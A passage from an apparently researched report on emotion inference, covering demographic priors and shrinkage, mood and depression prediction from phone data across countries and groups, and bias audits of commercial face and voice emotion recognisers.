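Here n is the number of reports from the person, and k is the within-person variance (how much one person's reports vary over time) divided by the between-person variance (how much people differ in their usual levels). If everyone's mood swings widely around a similar level, k is large and we learn little about the person from a single report. Actuaries use the same formula to set premiums for customers with short claims histories.

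With k = 2, the weight on the person's own average is 0.33 after one report, 0.83 after ten and 0.94 after thirty. Suppose women of Maria's age rate their stress at 4 out of 10 on average, and her own ratings average 7. The estimate of her usual stress is 5 after one report, 6.5 after ten and 6.8 after thirty.

By the same formula, the choice of group soon stops mattering as reports accumulate. Suppose the app lists Maria as a man by mistake, and men's average is 3.6. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between the groups is d = 0.2. The mistake lowers her estimate by 0.27 points after one report, 0.07 after ten and less than 0.03 after thirty. Group data therefore matter mainly for new users, and even for them the effect here is small.

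For real moods, k often seems to be below 2. Researchers who collect repeated mood reports usually publish the share of the variance that lies between people, and k is the remaining share divided by that one. In the pooled diary data of *Predictors of affect across social contexts*, stable differences between people accounted for between 51% and 65% of the variation in daily feelings, so k is between about 0.5 and 1. *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life* reports shares of 52% for positive and 59% for negative feelings in the moment, which also put k below 1. The highest k here is about 1.9, for adolescents' negative feelings in *Parent–adolescent interaction quality and adolescent affect*, where the share was 35%. With k = 1, a person's own average should get half the weight after one report and 91% after ten.

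These shares also show that a person's own history is much more useful than a demographic fact. In the diaries, a person's usual level accounted for more than half of the variation in daily feelings, while a gender difference of d = 0.2 would account for about 1%.

The basic shrinkage formula treats each report as separate evidence, so it gives thirty ratings from one bad afternoon the same weight as thirty from different days, when they should count for much less. It also assumes that a person's usual level stays the same. If Maria gets divorced, last year's ratings may be a poor guide to this year's, so a good system would give old reports less weight. Finally, the formula estimates only how she usually feels. Between 35% and 49% of the variation in the diaries was fluctuation within the same person, which neither her own average nor her group's can capture. To infer how she feels now,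 the system still needs a current signal.

### The ecological fallacy

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of treating a fact about a group as a fact about its members. Charts of averages make this mistake more likely because averaging removes the spread within each group. The average anxiety levels of eight age brackets, for example, may lie almost on a straight line even if age explains only 1% of the differences in anxiety between individuals.

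In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues studied annotators, the people who label text for training AI. They tested whether knowing an annotator's demographic groups improves predictions about that person when a model can already learn from their behaviour. Earlier research had found that white annotators are on average more likely to label African-American Vernacular English as toxic, but that doesn't mean every white annotator is.

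Their data contained 111,780 judgments from 5,002 Americans, about 22 each, on whether online comments were toxic. The baseline model had a shared component that read the comment and a separate output layer for each annotator. The researchers then added a layer for each gender group, so that all the women, for example, shared one, and did the same for age, education and sexual orientation. As a control, they randomly shuffled the annotators among the groups, which kept the extra layers but made the groups meaningless.

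Adding group layers did not significantly improve the predictions. On a scale where 100 is perfect, predictions of women's judgments scored 62.23 without group layers, 62.25 with real groups and 62.41 with random ones. For men, the scores were 68.00, 67.66 and 67.63. Shrinkage would predict a result like this, because the model already had about 22 examples of each person's own behaviour. The researchers accept that groups can help "as base rates or priors", and they tested only one attribute at a time.

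A stronger test of the group prior uses people the model has no data on. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) ran such a test with 2,614 annotators and 147,297 ratings of how intimate, offensive, polite, safe or positive a text was. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small language model, to predict each person's rating from the text alone, the text plus the person's age, gender, race and education, or the text plus an ID number.

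When the training data included other ratings by the same people, demographic facts improved predictions a little, and a person's ID number improved them much more. Adding demographics to the ID brought no further gain. For people the model had never seen, adding demographics to the text barely improved predictions. Shrinkage gives a group average the most weight for new users, so this result weakens the case for demographic profiles.

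In the first test, the gains from demographics came mostly from annotators with a rare combination of attributes. In the intimacy data, sixteen people were white women aged 18 to 24 with a college degree, but only one was a Black man aged 35 to 39 with no more than a high-school education. His demographic profile was unique, so the model could use it to learn his personal habits. There was no consistent gain for the most common profiles. A company that tests its demographic profiles on existing users could easily mistake what it has learned about a few individuals for knowledge about a group.

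The evidence is mixed. In a 2023 study by Eve Fleisig and co-authors, demographics improved predictions of individual ratings, but ID numbers made them worse than using the text alone. Orlikowski and colleagues suggest that differences in the datasets or models might explain the conflict, but nobody has settled it. Both of Orlikowski's studies used American annotators, so they can't show how much culture would add across countries. The predictions were also of how people judge a text, which is closer to perceived emotion than to what the annotators felt themselves.

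### When a group prior does help

A group average improves a guess about one person when the system has little evidence about that person, the groups differ substantially, and the average is accurate. A language model's assumptions about groups may be inaccurate, because the model learns them from its training text and nobody has to check them against a survey. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared 23 open models with real groups of annotators who rated texts for politeness, intimacy and offensiveness. Adding a demographic profile to the prompt moved the models' predictions towards the real judgments of majority groups and away from those of minority groups.

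Priors can also be wrong about how much a group's members agree. In one of Occhipinti and colleagues' examples, four women rated a Reddit comment about laws on women's bodies. Two found it not offensive at all, one chose the middle of the scale and one found it very offensive. With a woman's profile in the prompt, the largest Llama model in the study put 84% of its probability on "not offensive at all". Four raters can't establish what women in general think, but these four disagreed much more than the model predicted.

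A group average that was accurate when it was measured can still be out of date. Matsumoto's survey of display rules dates from 1998, so a designer who applies it to today's teenagers, who were born later, is assuming that the rules haven't changed.

The average also has to come from the right situation, since a gender difference can reverse between mathematics and English lessons. Sometimes the situation alone can be enough for a guess. Knowing that someone is a student an hour before a final exam probably predicts anxiety better than knowing that she is a woman of 20, though only until the exam is over. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim, 2026) found that how strongly an attribute shapes people's labels does not predict whether adding it to a language model's prompt brings the model's answers closer to theirs.

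Finally, the prior has to lose influence as the system gathers evidence about the person, as it partly does in Affectiva's design. A system that applied the same 30% prior to a woman's thousandth raised voice as to her first would in effect fix w at zero, turning its prior into an emotional stereotype. Using even an accurate prior may be unfair to the person, whether or not it improves the guess.

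## How well do behavioural records predict mood, and for whom do they fail?

A person's past moods predict her feelings better than her age or gender does, but someone has to record them. People tire of rating their moods, and response rates fall markedly after about two weeks, according to research cited in *Mobile Phone-Based Unobtrusive Ecological Momentary Assessment of Day-to-Day Mood* (Asselbergs, Ruwaard and colleagues, 2016). A phone can log its owner's behaviour for years without any effort from her. If that behaviour reflects her moods, the log could keep an emotional profile up to date without her ratings.

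Researchers try to predict momentary emotions, moods or depression, and success with one is not evidence of success with another. A momentary emotion is a reaction to a particular event and usually passes within minutes. A mood is milder, builds up over many events and can last for days. Depression is a clinical condition. Researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire about symptoms over the past two weeks, and a high score suggests depression but is not a diagnosis. Phone studies mostly concern moods and depression, while software that analyses faces and voices mostly concerns momentary emotions.

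### From a phone log to a mood

Suppose an app asks Maria at 3 p.m. how she feels, and she taps "negative". That answer is a self-report label. The software converts what her phone recorded between 2:55 and 3:05 into features, which are numbers such as steps taken, minutes spent on social apps and the strength of nearby Wi-Fi signals. Researchers use thousands of these paired features and labels from many people to train a model to learn which combinations of features tend to accompany negative answers. They then test the model on features whose labels it has not seen and compare its predictions with what people reported.

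Meegahapola, Droz and colleagues (2022) took this approach in *Generalization and Personalization of Mobile Sensing-Based Mood Inference Models*, using 105 features for each report. The data can also include heart rate from a wearable, typing speed from a keyboard app and word counts from social media posts.

### Strangers and known users

The accuracy of such a model depends heavily on whose data the researchers set aside for testing. Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017) explain why in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, using a hypothetical tool that diagnoses Parkinson's disease from walking speed. Two healthy people walk at 1 and 0.4 metres per second, and two patients at 0.6 and 0.2. Speed predicts the disease poorly here, and a model classifying a person whose data it wasn't trained on will be right about half the time.

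Now suppose the researchers measure each person ten times and choose the test measurements at random. When the model classifies somebody walking at 0.4 metres per second, its training data already include other measurements at exactly that speed, all labelled "healthy". It scores 100% by recognising the person, without learning anything about the disease.

The effect is large in real data too. Saeb and colleagues trained models to recognise activities such as sitting and climbing stairs, using phone data from 30 people. The error rate was about 2% when the same people appeared in the training and test data, and between 7% and 27% when they didn't, depending on how many people the model was trained on. Almost half the studies in their review of clinical prediction from phones and wearables had used the same people for training and testing.

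Mood models have the same weakness. If Ben often reports a bad mood and Ana rarely does, a model can learn to recognise Ben's phone from his home Wi-Fi and favourite apps, and predict a bad mood for him. It will be right fairly often without detecting any change in how he feels.

Testing a model on users already in its training data is reasonable for estimating how well an app will work for someone who has used it for a month. But the model should then be trained on earlier weeks and tested on later ones.

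### MoodScope and an attempt to repeat it

*MoodScope* (LiKamWa, Liu and colleagues, 2013), the pioneering study of mood and phone use, followed 32 iPhone users in China and the United States, most of them students, for two months. Participants rated their mood four times a day, and the researchers averaged the ratings into a daily score from 1 to 5. The software predicted this score from calls, texts, emails, web browsing, app use and location, and a prediction counted as correct if it was within half a point. Predictions were correct 66% of the time when the model was trained on other people's data and 93% when it was trained on the user's own.

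The 66% is lower than the score from guessing an average mood every day, which was 73%. Most moods in the study were neutral or mildly pleasant, so a system could do well by never predicting an unusual mood. After ten days of personal data, a model that combined a user's data with everyone else's reached 72%, still no better than guessing the average.

The 93% beats the guess, but there are two reasons to doubt it. The software could choose from 128 features and had only about 60 days of data per user, so it could easily find patterns that arose by chance. It also predicted each day using data from all the other days, including later ones, which a working app could not do.

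Asselbergs and colleagues tried to repeat the result with Dutch students and analysed six weeks of data from 27 of them. Their personalised phone models predicted 55% to 76% of daily scores correctly, depending on the mood scale. Predicting each student's own average, without phone data, was correct for 62% to 85%. The phone models also tended to do worse than this average-based prediction when they were trained only on past days.

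The replication was shorter than the original and lacked email, browsing and location data. Asselbergs and colleagues doubt that these would have changed the main finding, because the method fits chance patterns too easily. They suggest that better features or methods might still work, but concluded that the average of past answers was enough for students like theirs.

### Eight countries, one protocol

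Meegahapola and colleagues ran a much larger study in autumn 2020. They collected 329,974 self-reports from 678 students in eight countries, using the same Android app and translated questions. For four weeks, the app asked students every 30 to 60 minutes how positive or negative they felt at that moment. The researchers call these ratings mood, but they are closer to momentary feelings than MoodScope's daily averages are.

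They trained models to sort reports into two classes (negative or not) or three (negative, neutral or positive), and measured performance with AUROC. In the two-class case, this is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen negative report a higher "negative" score than a randomly chosen non-negative one. A score of .50 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Each model came in two versions. The population-level version learned from about 80% of the students and was tested on the rest, who were strangers to it. The hybrid, or partly personalised, version also learned from half of each test student's reports and had to predict the other half. The researchers kept the training sets the same size, so the hybrid had no advantage in the amount of data. These are the scores for models trained and tested within one country:

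| Country | Students | Strangers, 2 classes | Strangers, 3 classes | Hybrid, 2 classes | Hybrid, 3 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 41 | .51 | .45 | .78 | .79 |
| Denmark | 24 | .41 | .56 | .83 | .86 |
| India | 39 | .46 | .45 | .79 | .76 |
| Italy | 240 | .55 | .52 | .82 | .81 |
| Mexico | 20 | .62 | .62 | .98 | .94 |
| Mongolia | 214 | .49 | .49 | .85 | .83 |
| Paraguay | 28 | .48 | .53 | .84 | .84 |
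| UK | 72 | .56 | .52 | .91 | .87 |
| Average | | .51 | .52 | .85 | .84 |

The models were close to useless for people who weren't in their training data. Mexico looks like an exception, but it had 20 students, so each test involved only about four people, and the two-class score varied widely between tests.

The researchers then changed where the training data came from. The two-class results were:

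| Training data | Strangers | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Same country | .51 | .85 |
| One other country | .46 to .55 | .66 to .73 |
| The seven other countries | .41 to .56 | not tested separately |
| All eight countries | .52 | .83 |
| Europe only, tested in Europe | .58 | .89 |
| Asia only, tested in Asia | .51 | .79 |

The hybrid models scored .65 to .71 with three classes when the other data came from a single foreign country. The paper gives two different three-class figures for the model trained on all eight countries, .79 and .86.

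Mood models failed to predict strangers' moods even in the country where they were trained, so they had little accuracy to lose in other countries. Geography made a difference only once the model had some of the user's own data. An Italian student's reports, for example, were much more useful when combined with other Italians' data than with Mongolian data, probably because the model learned rules from the foreign data that didn't hold for her.

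The jump from .51 to .85 is the best-known kind of evidence for personalisation, but it doesn't show that the phone tracked changes in anyone's feelings. Meegahapola and colleagues split each student's reports by mood, not by date, so a 3 p.m. report could be in the training data and the 4 p.m. report in the test data. They also used chance as their baseline, whereas Asselbergs and colleagues used each person's average. Some of the gain may therefore come from identifying students and predicting their usual mood, as in Ben's case. Using each student's usual mood as the baseline would show how much of the gain comes from this.

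Meegahapola and colleagues cite an earlier large study, also with data from several countries, that had better results for strangers, with an accuracy of about 70%. But it reported results only for weekends, when prediction worked best, and plain accuracy can be high just because most people report good moods most of the time.

### Why the models transferred poorly

A model can transfer from one place to another only if a behaviour accompanies the same feelings in both. *Depression predictions from GPS-based mobility do not generalize well* cites evidence that people with depression move less and are less likely to go out. A model that therefore treated time at home as a sign of bad mood would have got the relationship backwards for the Mongolian students, who were at home for 90% of their positive reports and only 67% of their negative ones.

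The link between being alone and mood also varied by country. In most countries, students were alone for a larger share of their negative reports than of their positive ones. For British students, the shares were 87% and 68%. The pattern was reversed in China and Denmark.

Culture and infrastructure also affect how well behavioural records predict mood. Cycling was associated with good moods in Denmark, where it is an ordinary way to get around, but in Ulaanbaatar it may be only a form of exercise. Where mobile data is expensive, people may turn it off, and where phones are old, they may turn off location to save the battery. The software could then wrongly classify a difference in phone settings as a difference in behaviour.

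The European results fit this explanation. The Italian hybrid model scored .76 in Denmark and .78 in the UK, but no more than .70 anywhere else. Pooling data from Asia helped less, perhaps because student life in China, India and Mongolia differs more. These comparisons are tentative because they include only 24 Danes and 39 Indians. The pandemic had also moved universities to remote teaching everywhere except China, so some apparent differences between countries may be due to differences in their lockdowns.

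### Depression across age, income and work

The same problem appears within a single country when researchers move from students to the wider public. In the GPS study, a technique that predicted depression among students with an AUROC of .82 scored only .57 in a sample from across the United States.

Adler, Stamatis and colleagues (2024) investigated why in *Measuring algorithmic bias to analyze the reliability of AI tools*, using 16 weeks of data from 650 American adults. Participants regularly completed the PHQ-8, a depression symptom questionnaire. The model used two weeks of data on location, phone use and estimated sleep to predict whether someone scored at least 10, a common threshold for clinically significant symptoms. It achieved .55 for people it had not been trained on, and about .45, no better than guessing, for people who were uninsured, unemployed or on very low incomes.

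The model also tended to give higher risk scores to older people, women, Black people, poorer people and the unemployed, whether or not they were depressed. When Adler and colleagues compared healthy unemployed people with depressed people from other employment groups, the model gave the depressed person the higher score only 38% of the time. A clinic using this model might call in healthy unemployed people for help and overlook depressed people with jobs.

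Adler and colleagues' explanation is that the same behaviour predicts depression in one group and health in another. Among 18- to 25-year-olds, a one-standard-deviation increase in morning phone use was associated with about 54% lower odds of depression. Among 65- to 74-year-olds, it was associated with about 82% higher odds, although that group had only 22 members. A regular daily pattern of movement was associated with about 15% lower odds among people with jobs and about 55% higher odds among people on disability. More time travelling was associated with lower odds among people with health insurance and higher odds among those without.

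These reversals have plausible explanations. Young people may use their phones more for entertainment and friends, and older people more for necessary calls and information. A day of travelling may mean errands and visits for someone with a comfortable income, but repeated trips to a benefits office for someone poorer. The data also come from 2019 to 2021, when going out to work often meant exposure to Covid. None of this shows that phone use or travel causes or prevents depression.

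Personalisation raised the score from .55 to .68, but a much simpler method, repeating each person's first questionnaire result for every later period, scored above .80. Depression scores seem to have been stable enough over 16 weeks that the first questionnaire predicted later results better than the phone data did. Phone data could still be useful for detecting when someone is getting worse, but this study compared people with one another and did not test for changes within a person.

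Adler and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that adding demographic data to the model, so that it can learn separate rules for young and old people, may not improve its predictions. They recommend developing models for specific populations, and researchers have tried something similar with language.

### Words that signal depression in one group

A well-known finding is that depressed people use "I", "me" and "my" more often than others. Rai, Stade and colleagues tested this in *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* (2024), using the Facebook posts of 868 Americans, half Black and half White, matched for age and gender. Participants completed the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire closely related to the PHQ-8.

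White participants with more severe depression symptoms used "I" more. Black participants used "I" more than White participants overall, but their use of it was not related to symptom severity. Five groups of negative words, including language about worthlessness and not belonging, were also associated with depression only among White participants.

The researchers then trained one model on each group and tested both models on people they had not seen. The figures are correlations between predicted and reported severity:

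| Trained on | Tested on White users | Tested on Black users |
|---|---|---|
| White users | .39 | .13 |
| Black users | .20 | .13 |

A correlation of .39 means that predictions account for about 15% of the variation in severity, while .13 means less than 2%. A lack of Black users in the training data does not fully explain this gap, because the model trained on Black users did no better for them than the other model did. It even worked somewhat better for White users than for Black users. Collecting more representative data, a common remedy for bias, was not enough here, at least with a few hundred people per group.

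Rai and colleagues suggest that depression may not show in Black people's language, or may show in ways they didn't measure, such as tone or speed of speech. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School argues in a published reply, *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?* (2024), that the setting could explain the result. Facebook posts are public, and Black users who face prejudice may have more reason to keep their distress for private conversations. This seems plausible, and private messages or therapy transcripts would be a good test.

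De Freitas also argues that newer language models, trained on far more text, might detect what Rai and colleagues' methods missed. That is possible, but in the original study BERT, an older neural language model, did slightly worse for both groups than simpler counts of words and topics.

Later work has not settled the question. *Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features* describes the evidence for the racial difference as emerging. *Multimodal observable cues in mood, anxiety, and borderline personality disorders*, a review of reviews, still lists first-person language as the most consistent verbal sign of depression.

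How well first-person pronouns indicate depression also seems to depend on the language people speak. *Automated Speech Analysis for Screening and Monitoring Bipolar Depression* found no significant link between first-person singular pronouns and depression severity in Korean patients, possibly because Korean speakers often leave out the subject of a sentence. The patients' existing bipolar diagnosis may also have weakened the link. In *Detecting depression of Chinese microblog users via text analysis*, the word "I" likewise contributed little to the model, perhaps because depressed users often omitted it.

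Even a model that worked for Black Americans on average could fail many of them. De Freitas points out that they vary widely in education, income, family structure and cultural identity, any of which might affect how a person writes about distress.

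## Do face and voice systems read the same expression differently across groups?

A camera records a person's apparent age, gender and race in the same image as their expression, and a microphone picks up some of these traits too. Software trained on faces or voices can therefore learn to expect different emotions from different groups, even though no designer wrote that assumption and no stored profile contains it. The software may then attribute different emotions to two people from different groups who make the same expression.

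Researchers look for this by giving a system comparable faces or voices from different groups and comparing its answers, a procedure called an audit.

### Two audits of commercial services

In *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions*, Rhue (2018) tested two commercial services, Face++ and Microsoft's Face API, on photographs of professional basketball players. According to Rhue's article for The Conversation, *Emotion reading tech fails the racial bias test*, the 400 photographs were official portraits from the 2016–17 NBA season, so the players were similar in age, build and clothing, and all looked at the camera.

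On average, Face++ rated Black players twice as angry as white players, and Microsoft's service rated them three times as contemptuous. Face++ gave two of the players, Darren Collison and Gordon Hayward, almost the same smile scores, 48.7 and 48.1 out of 100, but it rated Collison, who is Black, 27% angry and Hayward, who is white, 0.13% angry.

The differences remained when Rhue compared players with similar smiles. Face++ rated Black players angrier at every degree of smiling. Microsoft's service rated them more contemptuous only when the expression was ambiguous, and the gap disappeared as the smiles widened. The Microsoft result fits a group prior, which would affect ratings most when the face provides little evidence. Nobody asked the players how they felt, and a smile score covers only part of the face, so some of the gap could come from real differences around the eyes and brows, although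 it is hard to see why those would favour white players so consistently.

Kyriakou, Kleanthous and colleagues (2020), in *Emotion-based Stereotypes in Image Analysis Services*, used more tightly controlled photographs. They came from the Chicago Face Database, for which psychologists had photographed people in identical grey T-shirts against a white background. Everyone posed a neutral face, and some also posed anger, happiness and fear, so each picture had a correct answer that didn't depend on an observer. The researchers sent 990 pictures of Black and white people to services from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. These are the average "angry" scores where they found a significant racial difference:

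| Photographs | Service and scale | Black people | White people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men posing anger | Amazon, 0 to 100 | 57.7 | 39.1 |
| Men posing anger | Microsoft, 0 to 1 | 0.417 | 0.175 |
| Women posing happiness | Amazon, 0 to 100 | 2.3 | 0.8 |

Kyriakou and colleagues interpret these results as evidence that the services can perpetuate the stereotype of the angry Black man. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the men in the first two rows were posing anger, and the services recognised it better in Black men than in white men. Only the third row shows the services detecting anger in men who weren't posing it, and both averages in that row are close to zero. The researchers found no significant difference in how angry the services rated Black and white men with neutral or fearful faces, and none at all for Google. Unequal sensitivity can still do harm, since a security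 camera with anger detection would flag a larger share of angry Black men than of angry white men.

The researchers also paid 321 people in the United States and 371 in India to label the 610 pictures that showed an emotion. American workers recognised posed anger in 67% of the pictures of Black men and 67% of those of white men. Indian workers recognised it in 44% and 50% respectively, a difference that was not significant. The platform rejected workers whose accuracy was below 70%, which may have removed the most biased answers, so it would be premature to conclude that people are fairer than software. Clear poses also leave little room for stereotypes to affect the labels. Kyriakou and colleagues cite psychological experiments in which people tended to see hostility in Black faces with ambiguous expressions.

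These audits are too old to show how current systems behave. Microsoft announced in June 2022 that it would withdraw emotion inference from its face service, and gave existing customers a year to stop using it. Amazon and Google continued to offer emotion labels after that, but they have had years to change their models. The audits are still useful because they raise the question of where such differences come from.

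### Who is in the data

One possible cause is that some groups barely appear in the training data. Verhoef and Fosch-Villaronga (2023), in *Towards affective computing that works for everyone*, reviewed 26 datasets of faces, voices, gestures and bodily signals that laboratories released between 1998 and 2018. Together they contain 1,121 people. In all but one of the datasets with a reported average age, that average was between 20 and 30, probably because many researchers recruited their own students. Few participants were over 50, few were Black or Latino, and most of the papers did not mention ethnicity. The creators of one brain-wave dataset gave volunteers a personality test and excluded introverts and people with unstable moods, because the technology picked up their signals less well.

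Datasets collected from the web are much larger but have similar gaps. AffectNet, one of the most widely used, contains more than 280,000 faces with emotion labels. *Bridging the Gap* (Hu, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2024) added age, gender and race labels to AffectNet and five other datasets. About 77% of AffectNet's training faces were white. Of its 3,999 test images, 27 showed people aged 70 or over, an average of three or four for each of the eight expressions. A model could misread nearly all of them with little effect on its overall score.

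Hu and colleagues then divided AffectNet again, so that the new test set included 1,061 people aged 70 or over. Two models that had done well on the old test ranked lower on the new one. They also re-divided RAF-DB, a smaller web dataset, and scored models out of 100 with F1. For anger, F1 combines the share of angry faces that a model finds with the share of its "angry" answers that are correct. A standard model scored 65.7 overall. Its score fell most when every age group counted equally, to 57.5, compared with 64.8 for gender and 63.2 for race.

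Other studies have also found lower accuracy for older people. Kim, Bryant and colleagues (2021), in *Age Bias in Emotion Detection*, tested commercial systems on posed expressions by adults aged 19 to 31, 39 to 55 and 69 to 80. The systems were most accurate for the youngest group and least accurate for the oldest. Pahl, Rieger and colleagues (2022), in *Female, white, 27?*, tested two research algorithms, which did best on people under 34 and much worse on older people. Age affected their accuracy more than gender or ethnicity did, and the two algorithms did better on different ethnic groups.

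A shortage of older faces in the training data probably explains part of this, but ageing also changes the face. Verhoef and Fosch-Villaronga list wrinkles, which can imitate a frown, and reduced eyebrow movement, which makes surprise and anger harder to detect. Training on more photographs of older people could help a model ignore the wrinkles, but it could not recover movements that the face no longer makes.

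### Angry men and happy women

A dataset with equal numbers of men and women can still teach a model a stereotype if most of its angry faces are men's. In *Less can be more*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and colleagues (2024) used software to estimate the gender of each face in AffectNet. Women made up 50.5% of the training images, but 28% of the angry faces and 60% of the happy ones. Their counts imply that about 13% of the men are labelled "angry", compared with 5% of the women.

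AffectNet collected its faces by searching the web for particular emotions, so these shares depend on which pictures people post and how others label them. They are not estimates of how often men and women are angry, but a model trained on the images cannot distinguish the two. It can improve its training score by treating a female face as evidence against anger. A designer might produce the same effect by setting an exaggerated prior.

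Dominguez-Catena and colleagues tested how much gender imbalance in training data harms emotion recognition. They cut AffectNet down so that each emotion had equal numbers of men and women. Then they made biased versions of the same size by removing one gender, either from every emotion or from a single one, and trained a model on each. They measured recall, which here is the share of faces labelled angry that the model also classifies as angry.

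| Faces removed from training | Gender gap in recall for anger |
|---|---|
| All women | 24 points, against women |
| Only the women labelled angry | 44 points, against women |
| All men | Little effect |
| Only the men labelled angry | 47 points, against men |

Removing all women from the training data did less harm than removing only the angry women. Men and women make broadly similar expressions, so a model trained only on men can still apply what it learned to women. But if the training data includes happy, sad and neutral women and no angry ones, the model learns not to label women as angry. Removing one gender completely produced an average gap of only 6 or 7 points across all the emotions, while removing women from just the neutral faces produced a gap of 69 points for that expression.

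No real dataset is as skewed as these, so the effect of milder skews matters more in practice. In an earlier experiment, *Gender Stereotyping Impact in Facial Expression Recognition* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar, 2022) used FER+, a dataset of small greyscale faces in which women were 50.1% of all faces but 36% of the angry ones. Removing the angry women produced a 29-point gap, but mild skews seemed harmless. The 2024 experiment, with about twelve times as many training images, found no safe level of skew. The researchers suspect that larger datasets make the stereotype easier to learn, but have not tested this directly.

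### When the labels contain the stereotype

So far the labels themselves have counted as correct. In most web datasets, though, they are observer labels, which can carry the observers' stereotypes.

In *Understanding and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Facial Expression Recognition* (2021), Chen and Joo tested whether people label the same expression differently across groups. They compared faces with the same action units, which are psychologists' codes for individual muscle actions. Raised cheeks and raised lip corners, for example, are two units that together make a full smile. Labellers called men and women "happy" at different rates even when their smiles were equally strong, so they were not judging only the movements. The researchers found a similar gender bias for "angry" in all the web datasets they examined. Labellers also tended to call younger faces happy more often than older ones.

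Datasets recorded in laboratories showed no such bias for anger, probably because their labels often come from the expression the experimenter told people to pose. Labels for action units, which describe individual muscle movements, were also mostly free of it. Chen and Joo suggest that a person coding a single muscle looks at one small part of the face, whereas someone naming an emotion sees the whole face, including signs of the person's gender.

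Biased labels are especially hard to detect when models are tested against those same labels. Suppose a dataset contains photographs of 100 Black men and 100 white men, and 20 men in each group were angry. Observers wrongly label 15 calm Black men "angry" but label everyone else correctly. A model that reproduces every label would score 100% for both groups, so it would pass an audit that compares accuracy between groups, even though it wrongly calls 15 Black men angry and no white men. A model that identified every man's real feeling would score 100% for white men but only 85% for Black men, so it would appear biased against Black men in the same audit.

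It is uncertain how often emotion labels are racially biased. Chen and Joo found no systematic racial bias in the labels they examined, and neither did Kyriakou and colleagues in their study of crowdworkers. Label bias is much better documented for gender and age. But most datasets have no independent check on their emotion labels, so a high accuracy score can't rule out racial bias.

Some researchers avoid this circularity by using labels that don't depend on an observer's overall impression. *Mitigating Bias in Facial Analysis Systems by Incorporating Label Diversity* (2022), for example, describes training with action units alongside ordinary emotion labels. But action units record only facial movements, and few people in web photographs have reported what they felt.

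The same circularity affects attempts to measure bias in very large datasets, where people can't label every image. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (2026) examines how age, gender, race and emotion appear in LAION-5B, billions of captioned web images that developers use to train image models. It classifies the expressions with Emo-AffectNet, a recogniser that agrees with AffectNet's labels 66.4% of the time. If the recogniser has learned that women are rarely angry, it will undercount the angry women in LAION-5B.

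### Voices

Voice systems face a problem similar to the one wrinkles cause for face systems. Excitement and anger often raise a speaker's pitch, and women's voices are higher than men's on average, so a pitch that is ordinary for Maria could indicate agitation in her nephew. Comparing each speaker with their own usual pitch would prevent this confusion, but a system hearing someone for the first time would have to separate their natural voice from the emotion, and it may do this badly.

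The largest test of gender bias in speech emotion recognition is probably *Emo-bias* by Lin, Wu and colleagues (2024). They trained 96 recognisers, using six datasets and 16 ways of converting speech into numbers, 15 of which were pretrained speech models. Overall scores were slightly higher for women than for men in most cases, but the gaps for individual emotions could be much larger. In a dataset of Mandarin podcasts, F1 was about 29 points higher for women than for men on happy speech and about 25 points lower on neutral speech, so the two gaps nearly cancelled out in the overall score. In a comparable dataset of English podcasts, the gaps were only about 2 and 3 points.

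The bias depended more on the dataset than on the speech model. Recognisers tended to do better on an emotion for whichever gender had more of that label in the training data, as Dominguez-Catena and colleagues found with faces. In the four datasets of acted speech, the correlation between the gender difference in labels and the gender difference in scores ranged from .35 to 1.00, depending on the recogniser. It was weaker for the podcasts, at .22 to .62. The correlation of 1.00 deserves less weight because it comes from a dataset with only four emotions. All these correlations come from existing datasets, so they are weaker evidence of a cause than the experiments that altered AffectNet.

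Newer systems use a language model that accepts audio directly. In principle, it can use the words, which have no pitch, as well as the voice. Pang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ERM-MinMaxGAP*, tested whether this helps, using lines from a television series in English, Japanese and German. They gave five models the audio alone, then the audio with a correct transcript. In this table, the gender gap is the average of four measures of the difference between male and female speakers, in percentage points. F1 is weighted by how common each emotion is.

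| Model | F1, audio only | F1, with transcript | Gap, audio only | Gap, with transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini audio | 45.9 | 52.7 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| Voxtral Mini | 44.8 | 50.0 | 5.6 | 3.3 |
| Kimi-Audio | 40.3 | 42.3 | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 34.9 | 34.6 | 5.5 | 4.4 |
| Ultravox | 27.4 | 32.5 | 1.9 | 4.9 |

The transcript narrowed the gap for three models and widened it for two. Its effect also varied by language. For GPT-4o mini, the transcript reduced the gap in English from 6.0 to 4.2 but raised it in German from 3.7 to 6.0. With audio alone, Ultravox looks the fairest of the five models, but this may be partly because it was also the least accurate. A model that does badly for everyone has less room for a gap.

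Differences of a point or two could easily be chance, since each language had only about 1,000 test clips. *A Feature-level Bias Evaluation Framework for Facial Expression Recognition Models* (2025) points out a related weakness in studies of bias in face systems, many of which include no statistical tests. The five speech models are also small or old by the standards of late 2026, so today's leading assistants may do better.

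A broader audit, *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (Elobaid, 2026), suggests that models of this type handle voices less well than faces. It tested four models that accept text, images, audio and video. Differences between groups were fairly small for images and video. For audio, accuracy was lower and varied widely by age, gender and language, and the models often gave the same few answers to everyone. The tasks included estimating a speaker's age and gender but not their emotion. The audio results are still relevant to a design like Spotify's, which would guess a listener's age from their voice.

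### Beards, glasses and drowsy drivers

The most recent audit of a face system concerns drowsiness, a physical state rather than an emotion, but the technology is closely related. A camera in the car monitors the driver's face, as in Affectiva's patent, and software checks for closing eyes, yawns and a nodding head. New vehicles sold in the European Union have had to include a drowsiness warning since July 2024, although many detect drowsiness from steering instead of using a camera.

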